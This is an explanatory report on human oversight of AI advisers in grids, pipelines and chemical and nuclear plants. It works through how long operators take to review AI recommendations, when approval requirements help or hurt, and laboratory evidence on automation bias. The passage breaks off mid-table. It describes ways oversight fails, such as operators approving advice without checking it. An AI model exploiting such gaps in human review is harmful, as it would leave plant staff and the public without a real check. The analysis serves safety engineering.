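# Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure when hazards develop faster than operators can review

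## What operators supervise and how quickly hazards develop

Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure means that people check what an AI system predicts, proposes or does in a power grid, a pipeline, a chemical plant or a transport network, and step in when it is wrong. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses the European Union's definition of critical infrastructure as physical or virtual assets and systems without which a society could not maintain vital functions such as health, safety, security and economic well-being. The EU's 2022 directive lists eleven sectors, including energy, transport and drinking water, but not chemical plants. Chemical plants are still relevant because people run them from the same kind of control room and because investigators have timed some of their accidents to the minute.

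That room is the control room. Sensors send it readings of pressure, flow, voltage or train position, screens display them, and alarms mark the readings that have left their normal range. Operators are the people in the room who supervise the process and can act on it. (Regulators often use the same word for the company that owns the plant; that company is the owner here.)

In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues worked with European grid, railway and air-traffic organisations to establish what these jobs involve. On a normal shift, a grid operator mostly looks ahead, checking which lines are close to their limits, how wind and demand will change that afternoon, and whether the network would still hold if any single element were lost. If it would not, the operator can change how lines connect, shift generation between power stations,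 limit consumption or draw on batteries, and tests the options in simulation software before choosing. Mussi and colleagues describe this work as largely manual and based on experience, with little help from automated assistants. Railway operators similarly adjust speeds, routes and platforms when a late train or a broken signal disrupts a dense timetable.

In an upset, something has already gone wrong, and the operator has to work out the cause from the symptoms while the readings keep changing. One fault can set off many alarms, and engineers call it an alarm flood when they arrive faster than a person can handle them. Actions also have deadlines. Mussi and colleagues use the term Last Time To Decide for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect in time, which is the deadline minus the action's lead time. If a tank will overflow in ten minutes and its inlet valve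 takes three minutes to close, the operator has seven minutes to start closing it. The available time runs from the alarm or recommendation to the Last Time To Decide.

### What the AI does and who has the last word

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the American and Australian cyber security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" influencing real or virtual environments. (Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes.) An AI that only forecasts or warns might detect early signs of a failing pump and alert the operator, who still has to think of a remedy. An AI that recommends also proposes the remedy. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives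 operators real-time recommendations. The software is intended to help them decide faster at critical moments, though this is a stated purpose rather than a test result. An AI that acts changes the process directly. CISA and ASD's ACSC mention small pre-trained models inside local controllers, which balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. They place large language models mostly in business networks, away from the controls.

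Systems also differ in how much control the operator has. With a human in the loop, the AI recommends an action and a person must approve it before it happens. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. With a human in command, people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the AI must hand over a problem, and the AI works within those bounds. Sharma and Pursiainen base their idea of "bounded autonomy" on such limits.

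Usage outside engineering is looser. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) uses all three names, but it defines human in the loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", as quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. This is weaker than requiring approval, because a company could meet the definition with a system that goes ahead unless somebody objects.

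The distinction matters most when the operator is late. Without a response, an in-the-loop system withholds the action, while an on-the-loop system proceeds with it. Designers can also set a timeout default, which determines what the system does if the operator has not decided when the available time ends. Neither blocking the action nor letting it proceed is always safe. The blocked action might have stopped the hazard, and CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

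### The steps of a review

Suppose an AI recommends switching the connections at a substation to relieve an overloaded line. The operator who reviews this has several things to do:

1. Notice the recommendation, on a screen that may hold a good many other messages.
2. Understand the state of the plant: which line is overloaded, by how much, and what changed.
3. Understand the recommendation, including where the current would flow instead.
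4. Check it against independent information. A second display fed by the same faulty sensor does not count. A simulation does, if its inputs are sound, and so does a reading from a different instrument (CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to use other sensors, and even their own senses, for this).
5. Decide whether to approve, reject or look for something better.
6. Act, which may mean one click or a series of telephone calls.
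7. Wait for the process to respond, and see whether it has.

Review time runs from when an operator notices a problem to when they decide what to do. It excludes the time needed to act and wait for the action to take effect, which depends on switches, valves and physics. The Last Time To Decide already allows for that time.

Checking is the only one of these steps that an operator can skip without anyone noticing. An operator who approves a recommendation without checking it leaves much the same log entry as one who checked it carefully. If the operator misses the recommendation or doesn't act on it, the omission is plain because the switches stay where they were.

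### How disturbances grow

Most processes do not respond immediately to a change. Dead time is the delay before an instrument can register any effect. For example, cold water entering a long pipe must travel its full length before a thermometer at the far end moves. Inertia then slows the change itself, as when a large mass of liquid takes hours to warm. Both give the operator time, but they also hide the disturbance at the start and the effect of the correction afterwards, so an impatient operator may correct twice.

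Steady growth is the easiest kind to judge. A tank with 200 cubic metres of free space that gains 10 cubic metres a minute overflows in 20 minutes, and after 10 minutes half the free space is left.

Self-reinforcing growth gives much less warning. A quantity that starts at 1 per cent of its dangerous level and doubles every two minutes reaches that level in a little over 13 minutes. It stays below a quarter of the dangerous level for the first nine minutes, and when it reaches half, two minutes remain. An operator who waits until the trend is unmistakable has used most of the available time.

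Chemical reactions that release heat can accelerate themselves, since heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction releases more heat. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the recipe at T2 Laboratories, whose reactor exploded in 2007, contained a second, unwanted reaction of this type that began only slightly above the normal production temperature. The cooling failed, and the temperature rose past that point. *Explosion at T2 Laboratories*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), states that the process operator had a colleague report a cooling problem at 1:23 pm and that the reactor burst at 1:33 pm.

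Cascades grow in jumps. One component fails or disconnects, its neighbours take on its load or lose its support, and some of them then pass their own limits. A cascade may pause and then spread very fast, so its speed so far does not reliably predict how quickly the next step will come. In the cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, and their loss pushed it higher. ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, set this out in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

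Hazard onset speed is how quickly a disturbance grows from its first detectable sign to harm if nobody acts. For tanks, gas lines and reservoirs, it depends on the free volume and the net inflow, so no general figure exists. The table rows for these systems give worked examples with invented round numbers.

| Hazard | Time | What the figure covers, and its basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical imbalance in a smart grid | Milliseconds | An order of magnitude that Sharma and Pursiainen assert without a measurement |
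| Grid voltage and frequency, Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 22 seconds | First major generator trip to loss of synchronism with the rest of continental Europe; ENTSO-E |
| Reactor runaway, T2 Laboratories, 2007 | About 10 minutes | Report of a cooling problem to explosion; CSB and AIChE |
| Gas overpressure | 10 minutes | Worked example: a closed section at 60 bar gains 0.6 bar a minute, with a limit of 66 bar |
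| Tank overfill | 20 minutes | Worked example: 200 cubic metres free, net inflow of 10 cubic metres a minute |
| Overload of a power line | Varies with the overload | Until heat expands the line and it disconnects automatically; Mussi and colleagues give the mechanism but no duration |
| Disruption on a railway | Minutes to a few hours | Time in which staff must decide, not the growth of a hazard; Mussi and colleagues |
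| Reservoir level | About 5.5 hours | Worked example: 1 million cubic metres free, net inflow of 50 cubic metres a second |

The recorded times depend heavily on which event they are measured from. ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage variations on the day of the blackout to 10:30, two hours before those 22 seconds began. The time for T2 is measured from when somebody reported a problem, but the cooling may have failed earlier. This is also the strongest argument for AI that warns operators, because if it makes an earlier sign detectable, they have more time to respond without having to think faster.

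The recorded cases come from conventional plants. They also apply well to plants where an AI advises the operator, because a reactor heats up at the same speed whoever gives the advice. They apply less well where an AI controls equipment, because it can start a disturbance.

### Automatic protection

Automatic protection equipment handles the fastest responses, tripping, disconnecting or shutting down a process at a set limit without human approval. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how it fits in with the rest of a plant. The process control system keeps conditions within their normal range, and alarms alert the operator when something has left that range and needs timely action. Trips act when a reading passes a set point tied to the safe operating limits. They bring the equipment to a safe state, such as shutdown, in which the process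 can remain without causing harm. HSE expects trips to be sufficiently independent of the control system, because a shared fault could otherwise disable both. It also favours fail-safe parts, such as a valve that a spring moves to its tripped position if the power or signal is lost.

Engineers avoid making a person the only barrier against a severe hazard because of human error as well as speed. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about once in every ten demands. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, it accepts a claimed failure rate as low as one in a hundred, but no lower. These are planning figures for safety assessments and refer to ordinary alarms, so they do not measure how well people review AI advice.

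Protection systems are crude, though, and cover only what their designers foresaw. When a vent valve failed shut on a reactor in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2024, the emergency relief system opened, but the runaway reaction made gas faster than the system could release it. Preventing the rupture would have taken a relief system four times larger, according to CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026). Equipment can also work as designed without fixing the actual problem. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* recounts that in the Iberian blackout, automatic load shedding began to cut off consumers as the frequency fell to 48 hertz (the normal value is 50), but ENTSO-E concluded that this could not stop a collapse driven by overvoltage. And switching off some processes does not make them safe. HSE notes that a heat-releasing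 reaction may need cooling or stirring throughout, so losing either is itself dangerous.

A trip also means lost production or customers without electricity. Owners therefore want operators to deal with a disturbance before it reaches the trip point, and HSE says alarms help operators do this, reducing the number of times protection has to act. An AI that recommends actions also works in the period between the start of a disturbance and the trip.

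### The question and the evidence that bears on it

A response that must come within a fraction of a second cannot wait for human approval. When a hazard develops over several hours, as with the reservoir, an operator can run a simulation, call a colleague and change their mind. The open question is about hazards that develop over roughly seconds to tens of minutes, when an operator has time to press a button but perhaps not to find out whether it is the right one. These limits are approximate, because half an hour is usually comfortable but can be tight during two simultaneous upsets or an alarm flood.

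Within the band, oversight has to meet two conditions. The time operators actually take to review advice under pressure must be shorter than the time available. Their review must also catch wrong advice often enough to be worthwhile, without delaying correct advice until it is useless. An operator who approves everything in four seconds meets the time limit but may catch no errors.

Engineers can calculate the process safety time, which runs from a failure (or from the deviation it causes) to the hazardous event if no protection acts, and work out how much of it is left for a person to respond. How people use that time has to be studied empirically. Laboratory experiments can isolate automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking or to miss what the automation did not flag, but the tasks are simple and the stakes are low. Control-room simulators are closer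 to the real work, though participants know they are not in danger. Accident investigations examine events with real stakes, but their sample is skewed because upsets that operators correct are seldom reported.

The most direct evidence comes from experience with AI systems already in use, where their owners publish it. Laws and official guidance set requirements for operators but don't show that operators can meet them. Some engineers have tried to avoid the problem of hazards that develop faster than operators can review by dividing the work so that a person makes the decision before the hazard starts. Most measurements of human performance come from conventional automation, whose failures designers can often list in advance. An AI's errors are harder to foresee, and operators trained on the failures of conventional automation may not recognise them.

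## Calculating whether a review fits into the time available

Engineers measure process safety time from different starting points. Suppose the level controller fails on the tank described earlier, which overflows in 20 minutes at a net inflow of 10 cubic metres a minute. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, defines process safety time as the time from the failure to the hazardous event, which here is 20 minutes. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) quotes that definition but calculates from the alarm set point, which gives 15 minutes if the alarm sounds with 150 cubic metres of space left. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) starts from the point where an automatic trip, or safety instrumented function (SIF), activates, because the time of the initiating event may not be known. If the tank trips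 with 50 cubic metres of space left, this method gives five minutes.

An operator who finds "process safety time: 20 minutes" in a design document could therefore badly overestimate how long they have. They cannot react to the failure before an alarm or a recommendation reveals it, and the Last Time To Decide comes some minutes before the overflow. Subtracting the delays at both ends gives the available time:

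available time = time from alarm level to harm − sensor delay − equipment action − process lag

The tank example assumes that the level sensor and the AI together need one minute to detect the change and display a recommendation. The inlet valve takes three minutes to close, and liquid already in the pipe keeps arriving for another minute. That leaves 15 − 1 − 3 − 1 = 10 minutes for the operator to review the recommendation, half the figure in the design document. This estimate is slightly pessimistic because less liquid enters as the valve closes. If the operator has to send a colleague to turn the valve by hand, the walk also uses up part of the ten minutes.

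### Steady and exponential growth

For a first estimate of the time from alarm to harm, Akintoye and Harrow assume that the process moves towards its limit at a constant rate:

time = (limit − alarm level) ÷ rate of change

When a hazard grows at a steady rate, doubling the margin between the alarm and the limit doubles the time before the hazard reaches the limit. The tank's alarm sounds with 150 cubic metres of free space left, which gives operators 15 minutes. An alarm at 75 cubic metres would give them seven and a half.

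Akintoye and Harrow, engineers at the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler, used this method on the design of a para-xylene plant, focusing on a column that separates xylenes from heavier liquids. They then ran each hazard through a dynamic simulation, because real processes seldom change at a constant rate. In one run they shut a valve above the column, and the pressure rose from its normal 0.6 bar past an alarm at 0.9 bar to the design limit of 5.3 bar. In another they cut off the refrigerant to a condenser, and the gas leaving a compressor warmed from 62°C past an alarm at 80°C to the limit of 120°C. In a third they drained the bottom of the column. In all three, the time from alarm to limit was well short of the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, recommends as the minimum for a safety alarm. They concluded that none of these alarms could count as a safety barrier.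 The designers also could not set the pressure alarm much lower, because it was already only 0.3 bar above normal.

For self-reinforcing growth, the usual model is exponential. A disturbance of size x₀ at the alarm level grows to x₀ × e^(t/τ) after time t, where τ (tau) is the time it takes to grow about 2.7-fold. Solving for the moment when it reaches the limit gives:

time = τ × ln(limit ÷ alarm level)

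When a disturbance grows exponentially with time constant τ, the margin is the ratio of the limit to the alarm level, and doubling it adds only 0.69τ to the available time, however large it already is. If τ is 5 seconds and the limit is ten times the alarm level, the disturbance takes 11.5 seconds to grow from the alarm level to the limit. Halving the alarm level adds 3.5 seconds. An AI that could recognise the disturbance at a hundredth of the limit would extend the total to 23 seconds, and no operator could check a recommendation against a second instrument in that time. If τ is 5 minutes, the same hundredfold margin gives 23 minutes.

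Early warning therefore helps a great deal with tanks and slow reactions but very little with fast exponential hazards. An engineer gains more time against fast hazards by slowing their growth, for instance with a larger reserve of cooling, because the time available is proportional to τ.

Using the steady-growth formula for an accelerating hazard is dangerous because it overestimates the time available. In the 5-second example, an engineer who measured the rate of change at the alarm level and drew a straight line from there would predict 45 seconds, almost four times the real figure. A display that extrapolates the current trend in a straight line produces the same error. Neither formula works for a cascade.

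An AI adviser affects only two parts of this calculation. It changes the starting point by detecting the disturbance sooner, and it adds its own computing time to the first amount subtracted.

### How long operators take

Ten minutes is plenty for some operators on some days and too little for others. Human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how often people fail at a task, represents this with a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that an operator has still not responded after a given time. A common version assumes that response times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Most responses then cluster around the median while a few take very much longer:

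P(no response by t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t ÷ median) ÷ σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which can be looked up in statistical tables. σ (sigma) measures the spread of response times. With σ = 0.5, about two-thirds of responses take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median.

The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. If operators respond to an ordinary alarm on the tank in a median of 4 minutes, with σ = 0.5, about 3 per cent will not have responded within 10 minutes. If an AI recommends a remedy and checking it properly raises the median to 6 minutes, about 15 per cent will run out of time. If the AI also gives its warning 5 minutes earlier, operators have 15 minutes and the figure returns to 3 per cent. For a given σ, the figure depends only on the ratio of available time to median, which is 2.5 in both the first and last cases. A check that increases the median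 by half therefore requires half as much time again to keep the same share of operators from running out of time.

Analysts draw such curves from simulator sessions, records of real events and, where they have neither, expert judgment. *Safety-related operator actions*, a report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the company General Physics, proposes a computer model for generating them. The model combines the demands of the task, the way the control room presents information and the behaviour of the plant to produce a probability distribution for the time to complete an action correctly.

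Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, still cites Swain's 1983 figures for nuclear control rooms, which give a 90 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and 99 per cent within 40. A lognormal curve through those two points has a median of under 2 minutes but a σ of about 1.3, so its tail is very long. After 40 minutes, the 4-minute curve above would leave about two operators in a million without a response, whereas Swain's figures leave one in a hundred without a correct diagnosis. Quite possibly neither is right, but the gap is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities from any such curve.

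Researchers within the field question how widely a single time-reliability curve applies. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024), which draws on joint experiments by Japanese reactor owners and manufacturers, warns that the relation between time and reliability depends on the accident scenario and the type of crew. In *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, Liao, Bone and colleagues write that variability of results is still a significant issue in the field, which has many methods with different assumptions.

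The time-reliability curve also counts only late responses as failures, so an operator who makes the wrong decision after two minutes still counts as having responded. IDHEAS-G, a general method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), accounts for such errors by adding the probability of a mistake in thinking to the probability of running out of time. Reviews of AI advice need the same separation, because an operator who trusts the AI may well respond faster than one who faces a bare alarm, and the curve would show an improvement even if the operator had stopped checking. These curves describe people responding to plant conditions, so the extra 2 minutes for checking an AI are a guess until somebody times it.

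### When a review is worth the wait

Whether it is worth holding an action until somebody approves it depends on six quantities:

- e, the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong
- c, the share of wrong recommendations that the operator catches
- w, the share of correct recommendations that the operator wrongly rejects
- q, the probability that the available time ends before the operator decides
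- Lw, the loss from carrying out a wrong action
- Ln, the loss from taking no action

If the AI acts at once without review, the expected loss is e × Lw. With a human in the loop and a timeout default of doing nothing, it is:

q·Ln + (1 − q)·[e(1 − c)Lw + (1 − e)w·Ln]

The first term covers the cases in which time runs out before the operator decides and no one responds to the hazard. The bracket covers the cases in which the operator decides in time. In those cases, the operator approves some wrong recommendations and rejects a few good ones.

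Assume that the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, that the operator catches 60 per cent of its errors and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of its correct advice, and that a wrong action causes ten times the loss of inaction (Lw = 10, Ln = 1). Without review, the expected loss is 0.50. The bracket, which gives the expected loss if review always finishes in time, is 0.21. Setting the losses with and without review equal shows that review lowers the expected loss only if the timeout probability q is below about 0.37. On the curve with the 6-minute median, this requires at least about 7 minutes for review.

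| Available time | Chance of timeout | Expected loss if a timeout blocks the action | Expected loss if a timeout executes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 5 minutes | 64% | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 7 minutes | 38% | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 10 minutes | 15% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 20 minutes | 1% | 0.22 | 0.21 |

With 5 minutes, requiring approval is worse than having no operator (0.72 against 0.50). This operator is fairly good at catching errors but doesn't finish the review often enough. With 10 minutes, review would be worthwhile even if the operator caught only a fifth of the AI's errors.

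Better AI makes the approval requirement harder to justify by this calculation. If only 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the operator has fewer errors to catch, but every timeout does as much damage as before. Review is then worthwhile only while q is below about 0.05, which requires about 13.5 minutes on the same curve. An owner who improves the AI without changing the approval rule could make the plant more dangerous.

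The last column of the table changes the timeout default. If the AI carries out its recommendation when time runs out, a timeout costs e × Lw, the same as having no review, and the expected loss becomes:

q·e·Lw + (1 − q)·[e(1 − c)Lw + (1 − e)w·Ln]

Whether review is worthwhile then no longer depends on q. Review is worthwhile whenever the bracketed term is smaller than e × Lw, which in this example only requires the operator to catch about one error in fifty. A short deadline makes the review less useful but cannot make it harmful.

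The case for executing by default depends heavily on the losses. Executing is the better default only if the share of wrong recommendations among those that time out is below Ln ÷ Lw, which is one in ten here. If the loss from a wrong action were 100 instead of 10, the expected loss would be 5 with unreviewed AI, 2 with a review that never ran out of time, and 1 with the AI ignored altogether. Where automatic protection backs up the operator, inaction usually ends in a trip and lost production, so Ln is modest and blocking becomes the more attractive default.

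The calculation also takes several things for granted:

- The operator who catches an error finds the right action in time, so a catch costs nothing. If every catch instead left the hazard unanswered, the break-even q would fall from 0.37 to 0.34.
- The operator checks equally well with 7 minutes or 20. If people under time pressure catch fewer errors, the table flatters the shorter times.
- Waiting is harmless until the available time ends. For a hazard that does damage as it grows, every minute of review has a price.
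- Recommendations arrive singly. A queue of them lengthens each review.
- Somebody knows e. An owner can count the AI's errors in normal operation, but upsets are rare and the AI may be worse at them.
- Timeouts fall evenly on correct and wrong recommendations.

The last of these probably matters most. Hard cases take operators longer to review, and an AI is likely to be wrong more often in those cases. Suppose that, with 10 minutes available, the operator runs out of time on half of the wrong recommendations and on 13.5 per cent of the correct ones, which keeps the overall timeout rate at 15 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.26 if the system blocks the action on a timeout and 0.36 if it executes the action. This reverses the ranking in the table, even though the AI's accuracy and the overall timeout rate are unchanged. An owner should therefore look at which recommendations time out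 before choosing a default, because the overall error rate is a poor substitute for that information.

### The rules engineers use for alarms

Engineers rarely calculate whether a review fits into the time available. Instead, they use rules for how much credit to give an operator and how many minutes the operator must have. They wrote these rules for alarms that did not involve AI.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that alarm levels should leave operators enough time to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition escalates, but it gives no number of minutes. HSE's more detailed guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, classifies safety alarms by how much they reduce risk. An alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten counts as a low-integrity function, but still needs closer management than an ordinary alarm. If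 an owner claims a larger reduction, HSE treats the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together as a safety instrumented system, to which IEC 61511 applies. HSE deliberately does not specify what reliability to assign to the operator, and warns that formal methods for estimating it must be applied by experts and are open to user error.

The factor of ten matches HSE's planning figure of one operator failure in ten demands, which is also the usual credit for an alarm response. On the assumed curves, the tank qualifies for that credit if operators respond to the alarm alone (3 per cent failure) but not if they have to check an AI (15 per cent). Operators would then need about 11 and a half minutes to get the failure rate back under 10 per cent. An owner who adds an AI adviser to an existing alarm could therefore lose the credit without changing the tank.

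Bridges, who runs a process-safety consultancy, says an owner may claim the one-in-ten figure on expert judgment alone only if four conditions are met. The operator must have at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act. The response must have clear criteria and instructions, one person must be able to carry it out, and the plant must show whether it has worked. If any of these conditions is not met, the owner has to calculate the failure rate or measure it.

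The calculation adds the times for detection, decision and response and compares the total with the time before the point of no return. Bridges sets the decision time at 5 minutes for a simple process and 10 for a complex one. The tank has a one-minute detection delay and four minutes of valve movement and lag, so the total is 10 minutes if the process is simple and 15 if it is complex. With 15 minutes between alarm and overflow, that leaves a margin of 5 minutes in the simple case and none in the complex one.

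He gives no figure for a novel fault because an operator who must diagnose one cannot count as a protection layer. This exclusion complicates AI oversight, because catching an unforeseen error in an AI's recommendation looks a lot like diagnosing a novel fault. A troubleshooting guide can list the likely causes of a high-level alarm, but nobody can write one for an error they did not foresee.

Bridges writes that operators normally need less than a minute to decide on alarms of this kind, and that 10 minutes became the typical decision time because of Swain's figures. The value is therefore a convention derived from older nuclear estimates. He set it for all assessors because different people had used different decision times when assessing the same response.

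After the time check, Bridges multiplies the failure rate by factors for working conditions, which he took largely from SPAR-H, a simplified method of human reliability analysis. The rate rises tenfold if the time available is barely adequate, about two-thirds of what the task normally needs. It halves if the operator has at least double the normal time and more than 20 minutes. His worked example starts with a failure rate of 0.0008 for a task that operators perform several times a day. Imperfect conditions raise the rate sixfold, and practising only twice a year raises it another sixteenfold, to about 0.08, which is just within the credit. Hardly any operator will face a serious AI error as often as twice a year outside a drill.

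He prefers measurement to all of this. Each operator faces each alarm in a drill, and a late response counts as a failure even if it is correct. One of his examples is a chemical plant with 20 operators and 130 safety responses, which would need 2,600 drills for one complete round. Many in the chemical industry think this would take too long. He says every operator at one nuclear plant spends about 60 hours a year demonstrating responses to critical alarms.

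Bridges asks for more than 5 minutes if the operator can respond entirely from the control room, and more than 10 if somebody has to go out into the plant. He also wants the whole response to take no more than half the process safety time. For the tank, that would leave only seven and a half minutes to detect the problem, decide what to do and operate the valve, so the response would not meet this limit even with the shorter decision time.

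Engineers also limit automatic trips to half the available time, a fraction Dearden calls "somewhat arbitrary". He interprets the margin as allowing for valves and sensors that slow down with age. It would cover a response time that grows by about 7 per cent a year for ten years, a rate he considers disconcertingly high for a sound design. This reasoning does not apply to people. On a time-reliability curve, operators whose median response takes half the available time miss the deadline in about 8 per cent of cases if the spread of response times, σ, is 0.5, and in about 30 per cent if σ is 1.3, as Swain's figures imply. Whether the rule supports the one-in-ten credit therefore depends on σ, which few plants have measured.

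### Nuclear time criteria

Nuclear engineers ask a stricter question, namely how long after the start of an accident a safety analysis must wait before it may assume that an operator does anything. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives an answer that varies with how rare the event is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set out the times in the 1994 edition, where n is the number of separate manipulations:

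| Expected frequency of the event | Diagnosis (minutes) | Action (minutes) | Total with one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 reactor-years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Between once in 10 and once in 100 | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Rarer than once in 100 | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

Operators are allowed more time for rarer events, presumably because crews have less practice with them and find them harder to recognise. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the 1994 edition covers accidents that lead to an automatic reactor trip. The trip stops the chain reaction, so operators use their allotted time to deal with what follows.

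These times seem to be based on data more than most of the process-industry rules are. Lee and colleagues trace them to simulator measurements from 1984, which the Electric Power Research Institute sponsored and the manufacturer Westinghouse also carried out, and say that the times cover 95 per cent of responses. But a General Electric conference paper, *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, describes the 1984 edition as a set of simple requirements for preliminary design, with conservative margins built in, so the times do not come from data alone.

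The standard's technical basis was also not available for outside review, so in 1995 the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised against using the standard to settle a regulatory question. In its letter *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), the committee wrote that its concern remained unresolved. It understood that NRC staff might endorse the standard for owners who wanted to rely on manual action instead of automatic equipment, and asked to see the staff's evaluation first.

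Other countries have used a single round figure. Korean safety analyses for accidents other than a loss of coolant assume no operator action for 30 minutes. Germany's 30-minute criterion requires automatic systems to control a design-basis accident for the first half hour without manual safety action. Because the figure is the same for frequent and rare events, it looks like a cautious design convention.

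Lee and colleagues, who work for the Korean plant designer KEPCO E&C, consider the operator delay assumed in Korean analyses too cautious. When a small pipe carrying coolant out of the reactor for treatment breaks, these analyses assume that the operator acts after 30 minutes, while the NRC accepted action after 10 minutes at the American plant on which the Korean design is based. Assuming a later response makes the calculated consequences worse and uses up safety margin. Lee and colleagues concede that someone would still have to verify that the American times suit Korean plants.

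The NRC tried to write a time criterion but abandoned the effort. It identified the need in 1978, when existing designs relied on operators for some urgent actions. A 1982 assessment, which the NRC's *Item B-17* reproduces, assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. The early-period figure is a tenth of the failure rate usually assumed for an alarm response in a chemical plant. The NRC acknowledged very large uncertainties and closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, because it judged that better training, procedures and simulators had dealt with the concern.

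In individual cases, the NRC has applied stricter standards than those in any table. *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how the owner of the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey changed the procedure for switching the emergency cooling pumps to a new water source after a small leak. The switch took more than ten manual actions, and the new procedure assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to complete them. NRC inspectors found too little empirical evidence that crews could do this in the worst case, when a particular valve failed to close automatically. The owner had tested crews on a simulator, but the simulator could not reproduce that valve failure, and the analysis did not include the time crews would lose to plausible mistakes.

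The same notice sets two restrictions on operator action that apply however much time is available. Operator action cannot replace the automatic protection of safety limits. An operator may perform a safety-related action only if a single wrong manipulation would not push the plant beyond its design requirements. Clicking "approve" by mistake is one such manipulation, so an AI recommendation that could break those requirements would fail this test.

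The current edition of the standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time manual actions need. An owner who applied that approach to an AI adviser would have to time crews as they reviewed its advice, including recommendations that are wrong in ways the crews have not seen before. A test with only correct advice would have the same gap as Salem's simulator, which could not produce the one failure that mattered.

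## Laboratory experiments on time pressure and automated advice

The worked example in the previous section assumed that operators catch 60 per cent of an AI's errors and that time pressure does not change this rate. Laboratory experiments can test both assumptions because the experimenter decides when the advice will be wrong and how long people have to judge it. The advice is usually scripted in advance, even when the experimenters call it AI.

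Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem that the automation did not flag is an error of omission. Neither subject expertise nor reminders about accountability seem to cure the bias, according to Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*.

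### When a check is one click away

Parasuraman and colleagues gave 100 young adults 10 seconds per trial to study a simulated battlefield map, pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose the artillery unit to engage it. Fixed rules about distances determined the right answer. An automated aid recommended a pairing, and participants could click a button to see the distances used to select it.

Participants chose correctly in about 83 per cent of cases without the aid, 94 per cent with an aid that was always right, and 89 per cent with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. With the imperfect aid, they did better than they or the aid did alone, though practice probably explains some of the gain over 83 per cent because everyone did the unaided trials first. They were slower and less accurate when the advice was wrong. If they handled correct advice as well as they did with the perfect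 aid, they were still right in roughly two-thirds of the cases where the aid was wrong.

The experimenters had selected two groups by genotype, and the group that did better when the advice was wrong also clicked the button more often. This link between checking and accuracy is only a correlation, although Parasuraman and colleagues cite earlier work by Bahner and colleagues that also found it. The experiment did not vary the time limit, but it does show that people can catch a good share of errors in 10 seconds when the facts they need are one click away and they can interpret them with a simple rule. Operators reviewing a substation switching plan seldom work under such easy conditions.

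### Less time to look

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people recruited online 78 pairs of faces each, for 2, 5 or 10 seconds a pair. After the faces disappeared, participants decided whether the pair showed one person or two, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final answer, taking as long as they liked. They could check the system's answer only against their memory of the faces. The researchers told participants that the system was right on 92.3 per cent of pairs, which was true, and it made two errors at each viewing time.

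A ten-second limit puts little time pressure on people in this task, because people with no limit usually decide in 5 or 6 seconds. The "before" figures in this table are calculated from the published averages.

| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Relative fall in accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
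| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 31.1% |

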